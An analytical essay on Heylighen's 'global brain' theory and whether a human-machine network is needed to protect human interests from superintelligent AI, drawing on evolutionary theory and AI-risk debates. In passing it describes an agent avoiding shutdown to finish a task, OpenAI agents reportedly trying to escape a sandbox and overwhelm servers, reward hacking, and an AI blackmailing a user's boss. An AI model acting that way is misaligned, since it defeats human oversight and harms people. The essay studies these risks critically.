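# The Global Brain and Collective Human-Machine Intelligence as a Long-Run Safeguard

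## What a global brain is and what it is meant to protect

The global brain is the intelligence that some theorists believe is forming from all the people on Earth, their machines and the networks that connect them. Its leading theorist is Francis Heylighen, who works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems. Supporters expect the network to solve problems that no single person or computer can solve. Some also expect it to protect human interests over the long run better than one superintelligent machine could. The idea predates the internet by decades and has drawn new attention now that AI systems work inside the network alongside people.

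### Heylighen's definition

In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000), Heylighen defined the global brain as the emerging intelligent network that all people on the planet form together with the computers and communication links between them. He later added other parts. *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, his 2011 history of the idea, includes knowledge bases, meaning stored data and documents. In an interview with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he included sensors and robots, but only "insofar as they help in processing information". *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society* (Heylighen and Lenartowicz, 2017) defines the global brain more briefly, as the distributed intelligence that emerges from "all human and technological agents" as they interact through the internet.

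So people, search engines, satellite data feeds, Wikipedia articles and the links between those articles all count as parts of the global brain. Heylighen puts vehicles such as lorries, along with tools and buildings, in the body of a "superorganism", a whole made of organisms that work together so closely that it behaves like one organism. The global brain is that body's nervous system. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act with some independence to carry out tasks over many steps, fit every version of the definition. The software agents Heylighen had in mind in 2000 were much simpler programs that learned a user's tastes and searched for web pages.

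The definitions cover "all people", yet Heylighen allows that individuals or whole countries might stay outside, as hermits once did. More awkwardly, he uses "global brain" in a narrow sense, for the software that makes the web intelligent, and in a wide sense, for the global community that uses it. The difference matters because software can only give advice, which a user may ignore, while a community can pass laws. Heylighen says he is talking about the software when he assures readers that the global brain cannot make them act against their will.

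Heylighen's statement that no one is in control is about where decisions come from, as an algorithm he designed with his student Johan Bollen in the 1990s shows. Whenever a reader opens two web pages in quick succession, the algorithm adds weight to the link between them, or creates a link if there was none. Each page displays only the links above a minimum weight, so links that few people follow stop appearing. Over time the links come to fit what readers want, although no reader or editor planned the overall pattern. But someone chose the rule and the minimum weight, so "no one is in control" cannot mean that no one has influence.

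Heylighen compares the global brain to a market. Demand steers what an economy supplies, and no single person sets demand, but governments still tax and regulate when the results are bad. On Principia Cybernetica Web, he expected the global brain to occasionally need similar correction, probably from a body representing all users. The comparison is a good one, but it also suggests a risk. Demand is desire backed by money, so a person with no money creates no demand. A network that works like a market could respond to everyone, but to some people far more than others.

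The education philosopher Michael Peters raised a related objection in PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019). Undersea cables carry 99 percent of internet traffic, large technology firms own a growing share of them, and in Peters's view whoever owns the cables will govern the internet. Heylighen concedes part of this. He told Goertzel that commercial secrecy is a major obstacle to a true global brain, since outsiders can hardly tell when Google or Amazon has biased a ranking for money. The phrase "no one is in control" fits today's internet less well than it fits the network he hopes for.

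### Where the idea came from

Comparisons between society and a living body go back to antiquity. In the 1870s the British philosopher Herbert Spencer based his sociology on them, but he did not go as far as proposing a social brain. He thought consciousness was spread through all the members of a society, rather than concentrated in one part as it is in an animal.

In lectures and essays from 1936 to 1938, which he collected as *World Brain*, the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, always under revision and open to everyone. A central, standing editorial organisation would run it, and Wells hoped it would have enough intellectual authority to direct collective life. This centralised design is close to the opposite of what Heylighen means by a global brain, despite the similar name.

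Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, supplied the grander, more mystical strand. He held that evolution increases complexity and consciousness together, and that after the biosphere comes the "noosphere", a global web of thought and communication in which humanity would reach a kind of spiritual union. The Vatican suppressed these views, and his main works appeared only after his death in 1955. In 1982 the physicist Peter Russell called a simpler version the "global brain". Some later arguments in this strand were weak. For example, the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress suggested that a new level of organisation appears at around ten billion components, supposedly the number of neurons in a brain and roughly the future world population, but Heylighen pointed out that the usual estimate for neurons is nearer a hundred billion.

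The computer scientist Valentin Turchin introduced the idea of a "metasystem transition" in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), whose title is a tribute to Teilhard. In such a transition, separate systems join into a new system with a higher level of control, as when single cells became many-celled animals. Turchin thought people would undergo the same kind of transition by linking their nervous systems directly into one "superbeing".

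Heylighen joined Turchin's circle in 1990 and founded the Global Brain Group with Goertzel in 1996. The Global Brain Institute followed in Brussels in 2012, with Heylighen as director. It received a substantial donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation, according to *global brain and the future information society*, a page by CLEA, the research centre that houses the institute. The institute set out to build a theory and a mathematical model of the global brain, and to study how the developments it tracked affect things such as democracy, freedom, peace and well-being. In 2026 Heylighen was still publishing essays on AI and the noosphere in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*.

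Goertzel recalls that participants at the group's first workshop in 2001 disagreed over whether the global brain already existed or would require some major transition, and whether it would arise by itself or need engineers. This disagreement has run through the whole history of the idea. Heylighen takes the middle position on both questions, and his descriptions vary accordingly. In 2011 he wrote that humanity "cannot as yet be viewed as a superorganism", but in a 2016 paper with Marta Lenartowicz, quoted by PESA Agora, he described people as already forming one.

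### Neighbouring ideas

Most writing on superintelligence describes a single machine. A superintelligence is an intellect, single or collective, that is far more capable than any person in nearly every field. In the standard story, engineers first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people do. The AGI then improves its own design until it is superintelligent, after which people's fate depends on its goals. This is the reason for concern about alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct agree with what people want or value. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold but did not exclude his food and his family.

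In a global brain, people are part of the system that does the thinking. Heylighen argued in 2000 that its goals would therefore be humanity's goals, because it draws them from the knowledge, actions and preferences of its members. If he is right, alignment becomes the difficult problem of combining the wishes of billions of people who disagree, rather than one of loading values into a machine. In newer work, Heylighen also warns that AI agents able to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with human ones.

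The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "collective superintelligence" is a different concept from the global brain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term for any system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. The definition depends only on performance, so the members need not be human and the system need not span the planet. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a collective made up entirely of AGI agents, in the extreme all copies of one base agent, exchanging information so fast that central planning works better for them than it does for human organisations. That would be a collective superintelligence but not a global brain in Heylighen's sense. Conversely, a planet-wide network of people and machines that was only modestly intelligent would be a weak global brain without being superintelligent.

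According to Harvard Gazette's *rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl holds that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years and asks engineers to picture a collective, self-regulating system instead of a machine. This cannot be right on Bostrom's definition, which takes existing systems as the baseline that a superintelligence must exceed. The disagreement is mostly about where to set the threshold. If it is low enough for present institutions to meet, a global brain has already arrived and provides no protection that people don't already have.

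Ordinary tools for group decisions, such as polls, prediction markets and forecasting platforms, are easier to distinguish from a global brain. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a planetary system that would collect forecasts from people and AI through open registration and incentives, then combine them by simulation into "predicted worlds" that anyone could inspect. The system would match a global brain in reach and include both people and machines, but it differs in having designers and a stated purpose, which is mainly to make the future visible rather than to intervene in it. Such a tool could still become part of a global brain, as Heylighen thinks Wikipedia has.

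This leaves open when a group of components counts as one system. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) considers this question for agents in general, contrasting a well-organised team with a random assortment of individuals who act independently. It also raises the possibility that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. This is a practical concern for the global brain as well as a question of definition, because the more the network is a single agent, the less obvious it is that its goals are those of its members.

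### Three claims

Proponents of a global brain tend to make three claims together. The emergence claim is that networks of people and machines are becoming, or will become, one intelligent system. The protection claim is that such a system would safeguard human interests. The necessity claim is that human interests cannot be safeguarded over the long run without it. Wells made early versions of all three. He thought that the gathering of the world's mind was about as inevitable as anything in human affairs, that it was a way to world peace, and that without a world encyclopaedia there was no hope of more than temporary relief from the world's troubles.

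The claims are logically separate, and any one of them could be true with the other two false.

A global brain could emerge without protecting people or being needed to protect them. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026) that AI systems will connect users, cloud platforms and everyday devices into one or more global brain networks that evolve goals and behave like agents. She also warns that separately owned AI services may organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that elude the usual alignment techniques. The resulting network would be neither protective nor necessary if it served people badly and a treaty limiting such services would have kept everyone safe.

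The claim that a global brain would be a safeguard is about what it would do if it existed. The claim could therefore be true even if the great powers permanently cut their networks off from each other, no planetary system ever formed, and ordinary governments managed well enough without one.

The claim that a global brain is necessary can be true even if the other two claims are false. Suppose rival states keep racing to build machines that no institution, networked or not, can restrain, and a global brain never forms. Human interests then cannot be safeguarded with or without a global brain, so it is true that they cannot be safeguarded without one.

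Heylighen clearly holds the emergence claim, and he holds the protection claim with some reservations about regulation and misuse. His position on necessity is less clear. In 2026 he argued that no independent AI system could gather a full understanding of the world without people and their instruments. That claim is about what a machine can learn alone, and it would take further argument to show what can keep people safe.

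### Survival, well-being and a say

"Human interests" covers survival, well-being and a real say over the future. Having a real say means that people can still change the future's course, and feeling content with it is not enough. Heylighen's writings do not separate these interests. On Principia Cybernetica Web, he lists health, wealth, security, knowledge, freedom and equality as the things that make people happy and predicts that the global brain will contribute to each.

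A global brain might protect both human survival and people's say in how they live, but it could also serve one at the expense of the other. A network that stopped every epidemic by dictating where people may travel would help them survive while reducing their say. People can also keep control and still fail to survive. Heylighen wrote in 2000 that control "will always remain in human hands", and added almost at once that this does not prevent humanity from destroying itself.

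The subtlest conflict is between people's well-being and their having a say. Heylighen has long argued, in *The Global Superorganism* and elsewhere, that the network leads towards more freedom and diversity. In the IEET interview he said he isn't worried, because people can follow the first recommendation or scroll through the rest, and so will get as much freedom as they want. Goertzel replied that the network might give more freedom to the few who want it while shaping nearly everyone else not to want it. Satisfaction surveys would not detect that loss, because the people who had lost their say would report that they were doing fine.

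### What different kinds of evidence can settle

No single method can assess all three claims. Philosophical argument can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises describe the internet. Evolutionary theory can identify the conditions under which separate organisms have merged into larger wholes, but it has few cases to work from. Nor does cooperation in those cases protect the individual members. The cells of a human body cooperate closely, yet the body disposes of billions of them every day. A mathematical model can prove that a group with certain properties outperforms its members, and experiments can check whether real groups have those properties. The experiments usually involve small groups and tasks with a known answer, conditions very different from those of a planet deciding its future over decades. Networks already in use have the scale and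 the real stakes, but we can't compare them with an Earth that lacks them. Past forecasts show how far to trust the forecasters, though a missed date does not refute the idea. Risk analysis can find ways for the network to fail people, but finding none would not prove it safe. The necessity claim is the hardest to support by any of these methods because it rules out every alternative, including those nobody has thought of yet, and a single working alternative would refute it.

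## The argument that only a network of people and machines can protect human interests

A safeguard can be useful without being indispensable, so the necessity claim needs an argument of its own. Most of the parts come from two papers that Heylighen published fourteen years apart. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, supply another. Fitted together, they make a case with six premises:

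1. An intelligence can learn about the world only through continual contact with it.
2. An AI system that works on improving itself, without that contact, gains less and less.
3. AI has no drive of its own, so its goals have to come from people.
4. Intelligence cannot work without values, and AI gets its values from people.
5. Every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of society, not from a better individual brain.
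6. Human interests will be safe over the long run only if an intelligence greater than any person's looks after them.

Premises 1 to 5 support the view that any superhuman intelligence will be a network that includes people. Together with premise 6, they imply the necessity claim. But neither Heylighen, in the 2026 paper, nor Evans and colleagues argue for premise 6, although the necessity claim depends on it. The premises are also in tension with one another. If AI has no drive of its own and picks up decent values from people, it isn't very dangerous, and people have less need of a global brain to protect them from it.

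### What a sealed machine can learn

Heylighen's *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) replied to the philosopher David Chalmers's analysis of the "singularity", the runaway growth of a machine intelligence that keeps improving its own design. The title alludes to a thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a vat. Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on a rich, constant exchange with the outside world through senses and movement, so a closed system could not become superhuman by working on itself. In his view, superhuman intelligence could emerge "only in a distributed fashion", as a network of humans, computers and other technologies.

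In 2026 Heylighen applied the argument to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Over thousands of years, billions of people dealt with the world and condensed what they learned into descriptions, procedures and scientific laws. LLMs have already been trained on most of what the internet holds of this knowledge, so he expects further training on the same material to add little. They can also look for patterns in raw data, but only where the data are good. Crime statistics might show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system can use them to predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has data on people's moment-to-moment feelings.

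The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi take a similar view of where AI's knowledge comes from in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They compare LLMs to the bards who performed epics by remixing stock characters and situations, and they borrow the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between frozen knowledge and the living intelligence that produced it. Yet their account gives a reason to expect more from a machine that has only read. They note that a mathematician can reach new ideas by combining other people's insights from distant parts of the literature. A machine that has read all of it could do a lot of this before it needed a new observation, and in mathematics, where Heylighen himself acknowledges AI's recent results, it may hardly need one.

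A bigger problem for the necessity claim is that an AI system could have contact with the world without having contact with people. Heylighen lists sensors, robots, satellites, microscopes and telescopes among the things that help people gather knowledge. A company could connect an AI system to all of them. His claim that no "independent" AI system could acquire such knowledge on its own is plausible if he means a system without instruments, but few developers want to build one. If he means a system with instruments but no human partners, he would have to show that machines can't learn to run the instruments themselves, and the argument about brains in vats doesn't show this. People currently install and repair most scientific equipment and interpret its results, but that doesn't establish the necessity claim, which is about the long run.

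People could also provide the contact with the world without gaining any control. An AI system could, for example, pay people to carry out its experiments, as a laboratory pays technicians. This would be a network of people and machines, and it would learn from the world as Heylighen says it must. But like most technicians, the people would have little influence over its aims.

Heylighen also argues that the future of a market or a society depends on chance, missing information and unforeseen events, so beyond some point extra reasoning ability improves predictions very little. He is probably right that no AI system will be close to omniscient. But the same uncertainty limits everyone the system might compete with, so it could still beat them, just as a trader can take other traders' money without predicting the market perfectly.

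### Whether self-improvement runs out

Heylighen bases his case for diminishing returns partly on human experience. Reflection helps people correct mistakes and understand things more deeply, but someone who only reflects never finds out whether the conclusions are true. He also points to research in the 1980s on "computational reflection", in which programs reasoned about their own operation, and says it led to no spectacular advances. He accepts that AI systems can already make the software they run on more efficient, but compares this to getting faster processors, which add computing power but no new information about the world.

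The 1980s programs are weak evidence about systems that learn. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Tim Genewein lists recursive self-improvement as one of four paths from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling up models and data, new technical approaches and better coordination between agents. A Russian summary of the essay, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at board games by learning from its own play. AlphaZero needed no information from outside beyond the rules of each game, because the rules determined who had won.

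A second summary, Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, adds that self-improvement can stall when the methods for evaluating results are unreliable. This suggests a more exact version of Heylighen's premise, that a system can keep improving itself as long as it has a reliable way to check whether it has got better. A computer can do this check itself for a chess move, a mathematical proof or a piece of code with good tests. But to check an immigration policy, someone has to try it and see what happens, which may take years.

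Diminishing returns are also compatible with steady progress. According to *Что будет после AGI*, the effective computing power available for AI has grown at least tenfold every year for the past decade, counting better chips, better algorithms and more investment. Suppose that a system's ability rises by one step for each tenfold increase in computing. Returns would diminish steeply, since the tenth step would require a billion times as much computing as the first, but ability would still rise by one step every year. The growth in computing may not last, and Genewein's essay warns about shortages of good data and limits on infrastructure. But diminishing returns do not imply that progress must stop at the human level, or that a machine above that level would need people as partners.

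### A machine without a drive

Heylighen argues from biology that AI has no drive of its own. A living thing must constantly rebuild itself from food and energy, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production, and it dies if the process stops. Natural selection eliminated the organisms that did this badly. The survivors have an urge to stay alive and reproduce and, because they had to compete for scarce resources, often an urge to dominate as well. An AI system produces answers for users rather than producing itself. If the electricity failed, Heylighen says, the program would stop and do nothing to restore the power. People select AI systems for usefulness, which tends to make the systems servile. Chatbots that agree with troubled users until those users lose touch with reality worry him more than chatbots that want to rule.

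Heylighen may well be right that learning from text need not produce a wish to survive for its own sake, but an AI system can be dangerous without such a wish. For example, an AI agent with a week-long task may work out that the task will fail if someone switches it off on Tuesday. Avoiding shutdown then helps with the task, whether or not the agent cares about its own existence. Farrell and Shalizi mention OpenAI agents that, without any biological drive, tried to escape their sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and overwhelm the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Heylighen's answer to such worries comes from his argument about values and search, so the absence of a biological drive is not enough by itself.

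He also makes an exception for agents that copy themselves, which he says could evolve drives of their own. Evans and colleagues report that agents can already split into copies to share a task, but this is still some way from the open-ended variation and selection that worry him.

Heylighen argues that the urge to dominate belongs to creatures that evolved by competing. If he is right, a network of people and machines includes billions of such creatures. People bring their care for one another into the network, but also the ambition that he blames for history's wars and coups. A tool with no drives of its own might therefore be safer than the global brain.

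### What 10^2000 rules out

Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up turning the Earth, including its inhabitants, into paperclips. A related idea, the convergence of instrumental goals, is that nearly any final goal gives an agent reason to gather resources, protect itself and remove obstacles. Heylighen thinks that a machine like this could not function, because an intelligent system needs values to decide which facts to attend to, and one that kept its values apart from its knowledge would have too many possibilities to consider. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, it is judging the taste and predicting poison in the same act.

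This is his version of the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about how a reasoner can avoid examining everything that might be relevant. He illustrates it by counting the answers an LLM could give to a question. If an answer has 500 words and the model has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 choices for each word, which makes 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible answers.

No computer will ever check that many answers. Even if each of the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe checked 10^20 answers a second for 10^18 seconds, more than twice the present age of the universe, together they would check only 10^118 answers, or one in every 10^1882. Heylighen is right that faster chips make no difference to a problem of this size.

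But LLMs routinely write good 500-word answers by scoring the possible next words and choosing one of the more likely ones, over and over. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 500-word answer takes five million scores (500 × 10,000). An LLM can't examine all 10^2000 possible answers to find the best one, but it doesn't need to in order to find a good one, and a dangerous plan only has to be good enough. A 500-word plan for a fraud and a 500-word recipe for soup are both among the 10^2000 possible answers, and the arithmetic doesn't make either harder to find than the other.

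The same reply works against Heylighen's example of obstacles. He is right that a machine could never finish eliminating every possible obstacle to making paperclips, since it would have to plan for hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and quantum fluctuations. But it would only need to deal with the obstacles likely to get in its way, as a burglar deals with the alarm and the dog.

Heylighen recognizes that LLMs get around the frame problem, and his explanation of how they do it is the more serious part of his case. An LLM learns to continue a text as a human author plausibly would, and human authors mostly write things their readers will find acceptable. After "Killing innocent people is", for example, "morally wrong" is a likely continuation and "a type of motor sport" is not. On his account, the filter that shortens the search is therefore also a moral one. He puts the chance that an LLM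 would propose human flesh as a raw material for paperclips at zero, except perhaps for a model trained on commentaries on Bostrom's paperclip story. This exception is odd because the story is widely available online.

The filter doesn't have to be moral to work. By Heylighen's count, a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60 possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10^88. Chess programs cope by estimating which positions are likely to lead to a win. This estimate is a value, and it is inseparable from the program's skill, as he says it should be, but it contains nothing about anyone's welfare. The frame problem shows that an intelligent system needs values of some kind, but it takes a separate argument to show that they will be human ones.

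Heylighen's separate argument about LLMs is that they learn from human writing. He thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts include criminal plans, but crime novels and court records are full of them. He also supplies a good counterexample himself, in which an AI tries to help a user who is about to lose their job by looking for incriminating information to blackmail the boss. People make plans like this, and the plan is short enough to find without searching through 10^2000 possibilities. Heylighen replies that developers can block such behaviour with guardrails, meaning training that makes a model refuse unethical requests and methods. Guardrails may work, but he admits that people may find ways around them. He is now defending the quality of the engineering rather than the claim that dangerous planning is impossible.

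Developers also no longer train models only to continue text. Evans and colleagues describe experiments in which models were rewarded only for accurate reasoning and developed a new way of reasoning that nobody had taught them. The new habit was harmless in itself, but it shows that reward can change how a model searches. Heylighen's paper discusses "reward hacking", in which a system finds a loophole that earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. As training depends more on reward, designers can rely less on models imitating the good behavior of human authors.

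Even someone who rejects the orthogonality thesis can remain unsure that a superintelligence would be compassionate. Goertzel, Heylighen's co-founder in the Global Brain Group, called the thesis "a very dishonest and misleading idea" when he spoke to the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He said that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values wherever it started, but that he had tried to convince himself of this and hadn't quite managed to.

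Heylighen's argument gives a reason to expect ordinary LLMs to behave decently most of the time. But if it proved that intelligent machines inevitably absorb human values, people would also be safe from a single machine and would not need a planetary network to protect them from that threat.

### Whether intelligence has always been social

In a *Science* essay, Evans and colleagues argue for the network on different grounds. They think the usual picture of one mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong, because earlier "intelligence explosions" did not happen that way. Among primates, they write, intelligence rose with the size of the social group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let each generation build on the last without starting over. Writing, law and bureaucracy created institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members.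 They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and say the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

This history has only a few cases, and they also fit other descriptions. Language and writing were new ways to store and copy information as well as new ways to organise people. Someone who stressed storage and copying could use the same cases to predict that the next leap will come from one machine with an enormous memory.

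The essay's experimental evidence comes from Evans and colleagues, who found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, do better on hard problems by simulating a conversation in which several points of view question and correct one another. When the researchers deliberately encouraged this conversation, they found that it accounted for the models' advantage in accuracy. This supports the idea that good reasoning is social, but the whole conversation took place inside one model. A machine that can supply its own debating partners depends less on other machines and on people.

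People would not be very prominent in the network that the essay describes, either. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion humans to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually with trillions. With one trillion agents, people would make up less than one percent of the participants. They insist that "humans remain in the loop", but this is partly a plan that depends on people building institutions for AI agents in which power checks power, as in the US constitution. People can also be in the loop without knowing what it is for, as the Sumerian scribe was.

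Six months later, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas returned to the theme with James Manyika of Google in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026), published by Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute. They suggest that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" that can do more together than any single model. In *Agent networks*, Mark Neely (2026) picks out their claims that a well-organised group of models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter, and that performance does not depend directly on whether a human, an AI or some combination fills a given role.

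If that is right, it supports the emergence claim but weakens the case for protection, because a network whose roles can be filled by anyone or anything that does the job doesn't depend on people in particular. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts this point for the quality of the output but not for accountability, since a named person has to answer for the system when it goes wrong. That is a good reason for people to insist on staying in charge, but it doesn't mean that the network would stop working if they didn't.

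### Machines as most of the global brain

The AI-risk researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy considered Heylighen's view in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, their 2015 survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, and placed it among the arguments for doing nothing. They replied that AGIs could be distributed too, and could come to make up most of the global brain. So even if superhuman intelligence has to be a network, the network might consist mainly of machines whose goals differ from those of the people in it.

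The reply remains convincing. In 2012 Heylighen could treat "distributed" and "includes people" as nearly the same thing, but a distributed intelligence might now consist only of AI agents. *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a safety proposal from five Google DeepMind researchers for "patchwork AGI", general intelligence that appears first in a group of cooperating AI agents, none of which has it alone. The researchers say that AGI could also arrive as a single model.

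The label "do nothing" is a little unfair to Heylighen's current position. In his 2026 paper, he supports guardrails, tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and caution about agents that can copy themselves. But the label does fit his view of one danger, a machine that tries to get rid of humanity, because he tells readers they can dismiss it.

The best answer to Sotala and Yampolskiy is that a majority of the parts need not have a majority of the influence. Most of the global brain is already non-human if one counts its computers, documents and links. The important question is whether the network could function without people. As long as people keep the power stations running, gather much of the data and decide what is worth doing, a network that harmed them would damage itself. This answer fits Heylighen's picture of humans and AI making up for each other's limitations.

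The protection lasts only as long as the machines' limitations do. It would be permanent only if machines always needed something that only people could provide. Physical contact with the world is a poor candidate, because robots and instruments can increasingly provide it. Goals are a better candidate, because if machines really have no drive of their own, a network would need at least some people to give it goals.

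But the network would not need very many people. It could take all its goals from a few thousand people who own the machines and still fit the theory's description of humans and AI working together. For everyone else, this might be no better than a single superintelligent machine controlled by the same few thousand.

### Who says that nothing else would do

The texts do not fully support the claim that only a global brain can protect human interests. In 2012 Heylighen used the word "only" about how superhuman intelligence could emerge. By 2026 he had softened that claim, calling the growth of distributed intelligence "the more likely development". He has said elsewhere, most clearly in 2000, that a global brain would protect human interests. But he does not say in either the 2012 abstract or the 2026 paper that those interests would be lost without one, and in much of the later paper he argues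 that the danger from AI is smaller than people fear.

Evans and colleagues also assert emergence. They call their vision "neither utopian nor dystopian" and say the outcome depends on the institutions people build. They come closest to claiming necessity when they say that AI on this scale will require digital equivalents of courts and markets, because correcting models one at a time through human feedback can't work for billions of agents. But that claim concerns what a network would need if it existed. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika say only that AGI "may" arrive through societies of agents, and that people must learn to govern them.

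George Zarkadakis, an AI engineer who writes about democracy, comes close to claiming that only a network of people and machines can protect human interests. H. G. Wells made this kind of claim outright, but about his centrally run encyclopaedia rather than a self-organising network.

So premise 6, that people need a superhuman intelligence to look after them, still lacks a defence, and it isn't obviously true. Health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s by keeping paper records and walking long distances. Their organisation counts as a superhuman intelligence only if the threshold is as low as Glen Weyl sets it. The coming centuries may bring problems that no ordinary institution can handle, but to establish the necessity claim, a supporter would have to name such a problem and explain why a treaty, a well-controlled machine or a better government could not deal with it.

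The premise is more convincing for people's interest in having a real say over the future than for their other interests. A treaty or a benevolent machine might keep people alive and well without involving them, but it could not give them a say, because that means taking part in the decisions. Some system that includes people does seem necessary for that, almost by definition, but it could be a parliament rather than a network of people and machines.

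## What evolutionary theory says about whether such a network will form

Several times in the history of life, smaller organisms have become parts of a larger one, and supporters of the global brain often expect people and machines to be next. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these events the "major transitions" in a 1995 book. Separate genes joined into chromosomes. One microbe settled inside another and produced the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. Single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years, which gives us few cases to predict from. The count also leaves out the cases where no transition happened. Bees and flowers have depended on each other for tens of millions of years and are still separate organisms, so mutual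 dependence is not enough to produce a transition.

### How separate organisms became one

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey writes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that in a transition of this kind, independent entities become parts of a new unit and come to share a "reproductive fate". A liver cell, for example, can divide but cannot leave descendants outside the body. Its genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm, so whatever helps the body have offspring also helps those genes.

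Shared reproduction is the most important condition, and two others usually come with it. The parts divide the labour, often so thoroughly that they can no longer live alone. The whole also suppresses competition among its parts, because a part that multiplies at the others' expense can destroy the whole, as a cancer does. This suppression can work without anyone in charge. In honeybee colonies, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which would grow into males, but other workers eat most of them.

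Rainey distinguishes evolutionary transitions that unite relatives, such as the cells of a body, from those that unite unrelated partners, such as the two microbes that formed the first complex cell. Relatives already share most of their genes and mainly need a way to reproduce as a group. Unrelated partners have to align their reproductive interests and find a way to be inherited together. People and AI would be unrelated partners, though an unusual case because people made AI.

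Turchin's "metasystem transition" covers many of the same events but explains them in terms of control. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, a transition begins with many copies of a system. Something then arises that coordinates the copies, and they multiply and specialise because the new controller can use more of them. Turchin also applied the scheme beyond biology, describing human thinking as control over the forming of associations and culture as control over thinking.

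Turchin's scheme does not require the new whole to reproduce. A global brain could therefore be a metasystem transition without being an organism in Rainey's sense, and the claim that one will emerge could hold even if people and AI never share a reproductive fate. The claim that it would protect people would be much weaker, though. Shared reproduction ties a liver cell's interests to the body's. Without that tie, a controller might coordinate its parts very well and still have no reason to do so for their good.

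### Whether people and AI meet the conditions

The best-known case for a merger of people and AI is the *PNAS* opinion article *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* In it, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that as people and AI grow more dependent on each other, the two could come to function as one individual, with natural selection acting on the pair. Their main model is the origin of the complex cell, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*.

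Shared reproduction is the hardest condition to meet. Rainey's 2026 paper considers three routes. In one, AI remains lasting infrastructure, like today's large language models, which companies retrain and update but which have no offspring. Such a system could change which people thrive, but the combination of people and AI would not reproduce. In another, AI systems copy themselves, form lineages and enter partnerships with people. In the third, AI passes from parents to children as part of the child's upbringing. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already suggested simply copying the algorithms on the parents' devices to a device for the child.

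Current practice is far from that third route. When a company updates its assistant, millions of families get the new version on the same day. Differences between families' AIs would have to last for generations before selection could act on them, but at present they last only until the next update.

A bigger problem for the global brain is that there would be only one of it. Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, reproduce and pass on their differences. If Rainey's third route worked, it would produce billions of small partnerships between a person and an AI. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, a blog post on the *PNAS* article, reads it as describing competition between whole cultures and the AI they use. Those units are larger, but there are still many of them. So the *PNAS* thesis, even if correct, predicts many units rather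 than one planetary system. Engineers or self-organisation might still produce a single global network, but selection between global networks could not have tested it, so the past transitions are weak evidence that it would work well.

Division of labour is further along. People already leave searching, translating and much programming to machines, and the machines rely on people for electricity and repairs. But most of these arrangements are still reversible. A translator whose software fails can use a dictionary. A human red blood cell, by contrast, loses its nucleus as it matures, which makes room for haemoglobin but leaves the cell permanently unable to divide. Evolutionary theory also gives no reason to think that people would remain part of the division of labour once machines could do their work. Species can lose organs they no longer use, as cave fish have lost their eyes.

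People suppress competition among themselves through laws, courts and police, although states still fight wars. AI systems face much less restraint of this kind. The companies that build them are rivals, and no authority covers all the agents on the internet. Evans and colleagues want courts and markets for AI agents, which would be a form of suppression, but these are still proposals.

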